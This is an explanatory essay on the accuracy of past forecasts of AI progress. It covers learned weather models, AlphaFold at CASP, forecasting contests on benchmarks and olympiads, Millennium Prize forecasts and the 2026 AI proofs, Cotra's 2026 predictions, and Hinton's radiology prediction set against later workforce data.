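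By 2026 learned forecasts were more accurate than physics-based ones for many parameters and changed less from one run to the next, according to an advisory committee whose conclusions ECMWF published in its newsletter. But ECMWF still runs its physics model, and writes in *Newsletter No 187* (2026), "Our objective is not to replace physically based modelling". On 12 May 2026 it upgraded both systems together and stopped running several experimental learned models developed elsewhere, including FourCastNet. It plans the next upgrade of the physics model for the second quarter of 2027, according to slides from ECMWF (2026).

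The AIFS also depends on the physics model, the IFS, which supplies the starting analysis for each learned forecast and produced the ERA5 training data. The Centre is now making ERA5's successor, ERA6, which will cover more than 75 years. The first parts should come out towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

Schultz and colleagues asked whether one learned system could go directly from observations to finished forecasts, with no physics model at any point. Pangu-Weather and the AIFS don't do that. A prototype described in ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) does. It learns only from observations and now runs daily in real time, on grids of about 100 km and 30 km, but it uses a limited share of the available observations and is not an operational service. The paper's caution on this question has been reasonable for nearly six years,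 although a reader who takes its title literally will judge its forecast far too late.

### The blind test for protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring it in a laboratory may take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to calculate it from the amino acid sequence. Since 1994 they have tested their programs in the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. Teams receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the measurements.

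The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the width of a small atom). The score is the average of the four percentages, so 40, 70, 90 and 100 give a score of 75. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in CASP, roughly estimates in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that a random guess scores about 20, a prediction with the correct overall fold about 70, and one with all the small details right above 90.

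The best programs before 2018 compared a protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The programs used these patterns to list likely contacts, and separate software searched for a shape that fit them. From 2016 neural networks helped to find the contacts, so the established method used machine learning before DeepMind entered the field.

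### Forecasts after the first AlphaFold

DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the hardest category, proteins unlike any known structure, in December 2018. Senior, Evans and colleagues report in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* that it had an average score of 61.4 and scored 70 or more on 11 of 43 targets. Its network predicted the distances between amino acids, not just which ones were in contact, and a separate calculation then found the shape that best fitted those distances.

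AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, judged this to be about two rounds of ordinary progress in a single round. If the new trend continued, the average score might reach about 85 in "two CASPs, i.e. four years", enough to call the problem solved for the overall fold. AlQuraishi doubted that the trend would continue without new ideas, and warned that "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". The makers of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, wrote in *AlphaFold* that the problem was still far from solved.

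In November 2020 AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4. It gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, and only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Of those five proteins, two may have had no fixed shape and three were part of a larger complex. The CASP organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. AlphaFold2 used one network to get from the related sequences to the three-dimensional shape, so training could adjust every part of it to improve the end result. It also revised its own predictions repeatedly.

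AlQuraishi's written forecast of four years was two years too late, a ratio of 2. That is the smallest possible miss on the late side, because CASP takes place every two years. Privately, AlQuraishi had expected scores above 90 for most proteins only after about ten years, an error of about +8 years and a ratio of 5. AlQuraishi recalled this expectation after the event, but people rarely invent such large mistakes of their own. A doctoral student writing on Blopig, a blog on protein informatics, had chosen structure prediction as a thesis topic, assuming the problem would take several more years of work.

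Unlike most of the Go errors, these can't come from ignorance of the new method. AlQuraishi had seen AlphaFold, understood it, and extrapolated from a trend that included it. The forecast was about right for everyone else, since the second-best group in 2020 was roughly where AlQuraishi had expected the field to be in 2022. But AlQuraishi hadn't allowed for DeepMind redesigning its system and making a second leap. AlQuraishi also admitted thinking that such accuracy might be impossible without simulating the physics of the molecule. Palmer made a similar assumption about the atmosphere, as did Schultz and colleagues, and it may be the most common source of late forecasts in subjects with a good physical theory.

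### What AlphaFold replaced

The earlier prediction programs lost their purpose almost immediately. AlQuraishi wrote within days that the result "essentially obsoletes at least parts of our research programs". DeepMind released the code and a free database of predicted structures in July 2021, eight months after the test. A year later, the database held more than 200 million structures.

Laboratories still measure protein structures, and they added more than ten thousand to the public Protein Data Bank each year from 2021 to 2024. AlphaFold2 learned from that archive, much as the weather models learned from ERA5. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) likewise found that AlphaFold2 had not replaced experiments. The 2020 system predicted one chain at a time and did not show how a protein folds or moves between shapes. A forecast that computers would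 make laboratory measurement unnecessary would still be unresolved.

### Why people adopted these methods so quickly

Easy checking probably mattered most. A weather centre can run a new model on last winter's data and compare its forecasts with what happened. Chantry and colleagues could do this in a few months because each learned forecast took less than a minute on one graphics chip. A live trial also produces results every day. Biologists had CASP, and anyone who had measured a structure could compare it with AlphaFold's prediction that afternoon. Wrong answers during testing hurt no one in either field.

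Weather forecasting also has few institutional buyers. On the first full day of AIFS operations, ECMWF sent its customised data to 46 remote destinations. ECMWF alone decided to adopt the model, and it already had the computers, the archive and the customers. This explanation doesn't apply to proteins, where many thousands of separate laboratories took up AlphaFold. Each could try it free, without anyone's permission.

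Adoption was also quick because little had to change. ECMWF ran the AIFS alongside the IFS and issued both forecasts, and biologists used predicted structures to plan experiments they would have done anyway. A centre that had to switch off its physics model before using a learned one would have needed much stronger evidence than ECMWF had in February 2025, and it would have lost the analysis that learned forecasts start from.

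## Exams, olympiads and open mathematical problems: forecasts since 2021

Since 2021, several groups have published numerical forecasts of how well AI would do in exams and mathematics before the results came in. They avoid the main weakness of the evidence from Go, which is that it rests largely on recollections. They are all ability forecasts.

### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had compiled, in which the system has to produce each answer itself. Another was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions, predicted the best score that any system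 would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system reached about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Scores on a video-recognition test also rose somewhat faster than forecast, but scores on deliberately distorted images rose more slowly than forecast.

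Part of the miss on MATH was bad luck. Researchers released the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The release date doesn't explain the miss on the longer forecast. The same forecasters didn't expect a score above 50% until June 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that too fast. A system reached 50.3% three years sooner, so the error is about +3 years and the ratio about 4.

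Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which made some forecasters look more confident than they were. But Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, had no such limit when Steinhardt paid it about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026. The 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Some forecasts for the second year were more accurate. Steinhardt registered one in July 2022 and compared it with the others in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast, while the MMLU result was somewhat above the median for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were reasonably close on MATH but again far too low on MMLU. Two questions are weak evidence of anyone's skill,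 but they do show that some forecasters could correct for a large surprise within weeks of seeing it.

### The tournament of 2022

In a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, from June to October 2022. Some were domain experts. Others were superforecasters, who are usually not specialists and whom the organisers chose for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. Participants argued with one another and could revise their answers. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions, and they published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

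Four of the scored questions concerned tests of AI: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a reading test on long passages), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result AI systems reached, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

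| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The evidence that the experts forecast badly is that all four results went the same way, though no single result proves it. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. The results were not independent, because the same improvement in language models raised every score. If they always rose or fell together, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The actual chance is somewhere between these extremes. Even on the assumption more favorable to the forecasters, the superforecasters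 were badly wrong, while the experts' forecasts look too low but not absurd.

Steinhardt's second report helps explain the gap between the groups. In the first round, the superforecasters overlooked Minerva, the model that had just raised the MATH record from 7% to 50%, and gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. The experts may have heard of it in time. Their final median for 2024 was 80%, so they expected rapid progress and underestimated it only moderately.

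Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The typical participant nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare disasters, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have wrongly predicted that AI would not win olympiad gold, since no system had won it when the tournament took place. Taking the median of all participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median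 beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million.

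The experts expected more progress from technology than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate. They were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on climate, so it is hard to argue from the tournament that specialists are inclined by temperament to forecast advances too late. A difference between the tasks fits the results better. A laboratory can raise a test score by training one better model, but cheaper hydrogen and carbon capture need equipment that companies have to finance and build.

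People's accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks. The next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the domain experts at 9%.

### Forecasting the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Those still open included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions.

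Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The panel, known as LEAP, has 339 expert members. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 of them and 58 superforecasters answered this set of questions (LEAP, 2025). AI's assistance counts as substantial only if five specialists in the field judge its contribution original and important and think that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

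The experts' median was 20.4% for 2030, and the superforecasters' was 20.5%. The experts' median for 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

These answers depend on what "solved" means. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and one of the panel's organisers, explained that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires the solution to appear first in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, though the Institute can relax this condition. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must have come to accept the work. The Institute judges this acceptance by signs such as later papers, conferences and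 awards. If it thinks the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area, and decides after the committee reports.

Mayland noticed that a solution recognised by the end of 2027 would have had to be in print by the end of 2025, and so gave 2% for 2027. For 2030, the publication deadline is the end of 2028. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median, and thought the detailed rules might explain why other forecasts were lower.

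The medians are consistent with that explanation. If the chance of a publishable proof is the same every year, and the proof must be in print two years before the deadline, then 20% by 2030 corresponds to about 6.5% a year and 60% by 2040 to about 6.7%. Without the two-year wait, the rates are about 4% and 6%. The match doesn't prove that the panel allowed for the rule, because people who ignored it and expected AI to improve would give similar answers. If the panel did allow for it, the typical panellist gave a publishable proof about a one in fifteen chance within the first year.

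The rule can't account for much of the 2040 figure, because two years make little difference over a fifteen-year period. A median of 60% implies a 40% chance that the Institute will recognize no AI contribution to any of the six open problems by 2040.

On Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38% in November 2025, with 230 forecasters. Related questions listed on the same page had median dates of September 2031 for the next solution, whoever found it (61 forecasters), and December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis (only 21 forecasters). It can be reasonable to expect the next solution much earlier than the solution of any particular problem, because nobody knows which of the six remaining problems will be solved first.

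### The proofs of September and November 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, found by its AI agents. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

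Demis Hassabis of DeepMind made the closest forecast. Mayland recalled in the interview that Hassabis had suggested in early 2025 that DeepMind could solve one of the prize problems in about eighteen months. According to Mayland, news reports afterwards pointed to Navier–Stokes as the problem he had in mind. Hassabis's estimate was about two months too early, though a rival company found the solution.

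The table scores this estimate and the two Metaculus medians against two dates, the day of the announcement and the earliest day the Clay Institute could recognise the proof. The second date is two years after the announcement, even if a journal had published the proof immediately.

| Forecast | Date forecast | Error to announcement (years) | Ratio | Error to earliest recognition (years) | Ratio |
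|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, early 2025: a Millennium problem | mid-2026 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −2.2 | 0.4 |
| Metaculus, November 2025: next Millennium problem | September 2031 | +5 | 7 | +3 | 2 |
| Metaculus, November 2025: Riemann hypothesis | December 2059 | +33 | 34 | +31 | 11 |

The choice of date matters a lot for Hassabis and the middle row, but little for the Riemann hypothesis. A median from 21 volunteers can't represent the opinion of number theorists, but it does resemble the tournament's errors in one way. The forecasters seem to have judged each problem by its own difficulty and history, whereas an improvement in the solver makes all the problems easier at once. Two of the six problems were solved within eleven weeks.

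Mayland's account of the reasoning supports this. Mayland estimated that the problems had been open for roughly 100 years on average, with one solved, but that record measures how fast human mathematicians work. Mayland also considered AI's scores on hard mathematical tests but could not say how relevant they were to problems that need long, deep thought. The forecast depended most on how seriously to take Hassabis.

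Specialists were still doubtful in August 2026. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that matter for the primes lie on one line. The model failed, but proved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Anthropic announced that the model had raised the figure to 67.2%. The company did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told the magazine that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis.

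The proof came about three months later. Nobody in the article gave a date, so there is no forecast error to calculate. Maynard's remark was about particular techniques, and it could still be right if the November proof uses different ones. But a reader of the article would have thought a proof was remote. Like the Go programmers of 2014, the specialists were judging a known approach, and that is weak evidence of how soon someone will find another.

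### How the 2030 question may still resolve

The panel's question remains open despite the proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance", but expected that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. The Institute acknowledged that it had written the rules when formal proof checking was far less developed, but it still considered their principles valid and saw value in an unhurried evaluation.

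The forecasts for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no", because no refereed solution was in print by the end of 2025. Mayland's 2% forecast will then earn a nearly perfect Brier score, although AI produced the solutions a year before the deadline. For the 2030 forecasts to resolve as "yes", a journal has to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and mathematicians have to accept it quickly enough for the Institute to act. The Institute's announcement on the Poincaré conjecture came seven years after the proof was published, and the same delay would put recognition of the 2026 proofs in 2033 or later.

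A panellist who gave 20% for 2030 will score 0.64 if the Institute acts in time and 0.04 if it doesn't. That now depends on editors, referees and a committee, because AI's part is already complete. Either score will therefore be a poor measure of how well the panel judged AI's ability at mathematics.

Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), has an even stricter condition. An AI system must solve a problem while operating independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes solution, the median among 17 forecasters was still December 2035.

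### Forecasts that came too early

Some enthusiasts expected these results too soon. Aidan McLau wrote in 2024 that there was a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, but none did. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have an algorithm as good as he was at proving theorems by the end of 2025. That forecast was also wrong. Both appear in a yearly collection by the blogger jessicata, who found that most of the scored predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI. The collection is a convenience sample, and jessicata warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI.

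McLau's forecast was off by less than a year, since the Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026. A 60% chance for 2026 would have been a good forecast. In July 2025, traders on a small online market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 55% chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029. That is far above the panel's 20% for a similar period, though the traders may not have applied the two-year rule.

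Short-range forecasts of test scores have sometimes been almost exact. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers. The best result was 40.7%. In mid-2025, when the best score was 19%, the LEAP experts expected 75% by 2030. AI systems had made more than a third of that expected gain by the end of 2025.

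### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who has long forecast AI progress, works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the year, including one for METR's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that an AI system completes about half the time. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up recently.

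In February a new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. Within two months of the forecast, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that it was much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

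She had also named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She put the chance of AI being able to do it by the end of the year at about 80% for each easier task and about 20% for each harder one. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored the tasks as of 13 August, with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
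| Game play | Play a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2, a card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible in 2026 |
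| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as a named favourite | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, game play and game design a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Overall, AI was reaching the milestones about 30–50% faster than she had expected. At that speed, something she expected to take a year would take eight or nine months.

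That figure is an impression, and the ten tasks support it only loosely. Her probabilities imply that AI would accomplish five of the ten by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if the successes came at a steady rate. She counted two clear successes and two arguable ones. Measurable tasks may also overstate AI progress because, as she noted, tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. But people whose judgment she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic, and most of her errors turned out to be underestimates.

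The evidence of rapid progress is clearest in mathematics. Every AI system failed the hardest olympiad problem in 2025, but several earned perfect marks in July 2026. It is less clear whether AI had completed the harder task, because Cotra had asked for a finished paper. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people told her that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the papers alone. Radar Digital reported that the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis also still lacked a complete explanation for human readers.

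Organising the wedding had no such ambiguity. Cotra thought there was already a commercial reason to automate it and that she would have heard if anyone had succeeded. She expected the agents' unreliability and poor judgment to cause serious trouble in a real project of that size.

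## The view that replacement is predicted too early: radiology

Most of the forecasts discussed so far were about what a program would be able to do, and most predicted dates that were too late. People who think that experts predict too early usually look at jobs. In their view, a forecaster sees a learned method beat professionals on a test, mistakes the test for the whole job, and announces that employers will soon stop hiring. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in 2026 that pessimists about radiology confuse reading scans with the entire job. Radiology became the standard example because a famous scientist gave it a deadline, and because it looked like easy work for a machine. Nearly all the images are digital, and many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer.

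### What Hinton and others predicted in 2016

Hinton made the prediction on 27 October 2016, though some retellings say November, at Creative Destruction Lab's conference on the business of machine learning in Toronto. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", and added: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. According to the lightly paraphrased version in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, his reason was that a network can get far more experience than a doctor. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) records that he told the New Yorker the same thing the next year but said he had made the remark at a hospital, so he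 may have made it more than once.

The passage contains three claims. The first, that deep learning will do better than radiologists by October 2021, is an ability forecast with a date. The second is that this might take until October 2026. The third, that hospitals should stop training radiologists, is advice rather than a forecast, but it makes sense only if hospitals will soon need fewer radiologists, so it implies a use forecast.

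The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, makes a similar distinction between Hinton's prediction about diagnosis, which lay within his expertise, and his advice, which depended on many things outside it. Gans says the argument persuaded people in the room because success at classifying pictures had set off the boom in deep learning, and diagnosing from a scan looked like one more classification task. Two other leading researchers on stage, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not object, and Gans found the argument compelling. While working on their book *Prediction Machines*, he and his co-authors looked into what radiologists do and changed their minds about the advice. They listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take, using live images during procedures, and overruling the machine when the doctor has information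 it lacks.

A month before Hinton's forecast, the physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar one in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Predicting the Future* (2016), they wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists", the doctors who examine tissue samples. They expected this to take "years rather than decades", according to AuntMinnie's *Will machine learning turn radiologists into losers?*. They argued that hospitals could feed digital images straight to algorithms, which don't get tired. They also wrote that algorithms could already replace the second of two radiologists reading a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and would soon be more accurate than people, as quoted in Health Imaging's *3 ways machine learning will disrupt radiology*.

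At least one radiologist had a comparable timetable. Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, said in August 2016 that computers could be reading most routine scans, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, within ten years. But he expected radiologists to spend the time they saved on abnormal findings, procedures and patients (Mitchell, 2016, *Will computers replace radiologists?*).

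### Who expected radiologists to stay

Keith Dreyer, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told the profession's main annual meeting a month after Hinton's talk that AI would add to what radiologists do and would not make them obsolete. He was right, though he expected a great deal from the technology. RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016) reports that he also predicted that machine intelligence could surpass that of all humans combined in about 2029, and that software would "soon" write a precise report for every body part and every kind of examination. The second of these forecasts was too early, since most tools in 2025 still handled one question about one kind of scan, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

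Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, answered Hinton at the same meeting a year later. Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* reports that he compared radiologists to pilots, who gladly leave the monotonous parts of flying to the autopilot, though few passengers would board a plane without a pilot. He predicted that AI would not replace radiologists, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". AI has not replaced radiologists in the nine years since, but there is little sign that those who use it are replacing those who don't. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and with so many posts unfilled, hospitals could hardly do without the others.

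In the editorial *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, Langlotz (2019) gave a better reason. He pointed out that people compared algorithms with doctors on one disease or a handful, whereas a standard catalogue of radiology diagnoses has nearly 20,000 terms. His comparison with bank tellers is weaker. The number of American tellers rose from 485,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002 while cash machines spread, but his latest figure, 638,000 for 2018, was a projection.

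### Do learned methods do better than radiologists?

Whether the five-year claim came true depends on what "do better" means. In 2017 CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and companies have since released models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests on hundreds of diseases. If detecting pneumonia in one collection of X-rays is enough, Hinton's forecast was about four years too late. But nobody decides how many radiologists to train based on a result like that, and Hinton clearly meant more than one task.

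The best evidence from actual patients comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI first sorted the scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

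Of all cancers found either at screening or between screenings ("interval" cancers), screening caught 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got the all-clear, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports. In the interim results, AI had cut the number of readings by 44%, from two per scan to about 1.1, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

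The gain in the first figure seems to come mostly from extra cancers found at screening. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers (those found between screening rounds) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to show only that AI was no worse on this measure. The rates work out at about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Combined with the percentages above, they imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. AI-supported screening therefore found about 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up before the next round. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have stayed hidden for longer than that, and further follow-up is needed to learn how much the women gained from early detection.

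The trial supports Obermeyer and Emanuel's claim that an algorithm can replace the second reader. It doesn't test Hinton's claim that a machine will do better than a radiologist, because at least one radiologist looked at every scan.

Outside such trials the tools do less well. According to Mousa, a model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital whose data it was not trained on, because equipment and record-keeping differ. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at a single hospital. Developers also tend to leave blurred images and doubtful diagnoses out of benchmarks, so the cases that remain are the ones doctors also find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Knowable Magazine concluded in 2026 that AI now interprets images as well as trained radiologists,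 and sometimes better, but only for some images.

### Jobs, pay and vacancies

The implied forecast that hospitals would need fewer radiologists was wrong. The American radiology workforce has grown 10% since 2016, but not enough to meet demand. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open postings, 1,470 of them more than 60 days old, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa gives an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, not adjusted for inflation. The two averages probably describe successive years, since $571,000 less a 9% rise is about $524,000.

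American residency programmes, in which qualified doctors learn a specialty, also offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth in radiology employment between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations. The technologists who operate the scanners are in short supply too. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) puts the shortage at about 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, though Jones directs a training scheme there and has an interest in the subject.

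The Mayo Clinic had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025, according to The Decoder. Stempniak writes in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that Mayo became a heavy user of AI over the same period, with more than 250 models, mostly in radiology and cardiology. This often-cited growth of 55% in radiologists is more than five times the national rate and may reflect Mayo's success in attracting patients and staff. Still, Mayo's case shows that a hospital can adopt AI on a large scale and keep hiring.

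### Why the job survived

The usual explanation is that a job consists of many tasks, and automating one leaves the others. Radiologists also supervise examinations, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and decide how technologists should perform a scan. Some perform image-guided procedures. Herpfer, the economist who compared radiologists with accountants, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software takes over one or two tasks, doctors spend more time on the rest.

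The share of the work that would remain if a machine did all the interpreting depends on which radiologists are measured. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025) averaged two studies and got 67% for a wider category, performing and interpreting examinations. He also tried 80%, because his data leaned towards university hospitals, where radiologists do more teaching and consulting. On these figures, between a fifth and two thirds of the work would remain. That would keep the profession in existence, but it wouldn't keep every radiologist employed, let alone explain a 10% increase, so the bundle of tasks can't be the whole explanation.

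Growth in the number of scans explains much of the rest. The volume of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, nearly doubled in a decade, according to Langlotz. Some economists expect use of a service to grow when it becomes faster or cheaper, and this had happened in radiology before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital completed 98% more CT work within a year. None lost their jobs, Mousa writes, and Americans' use of imaging rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

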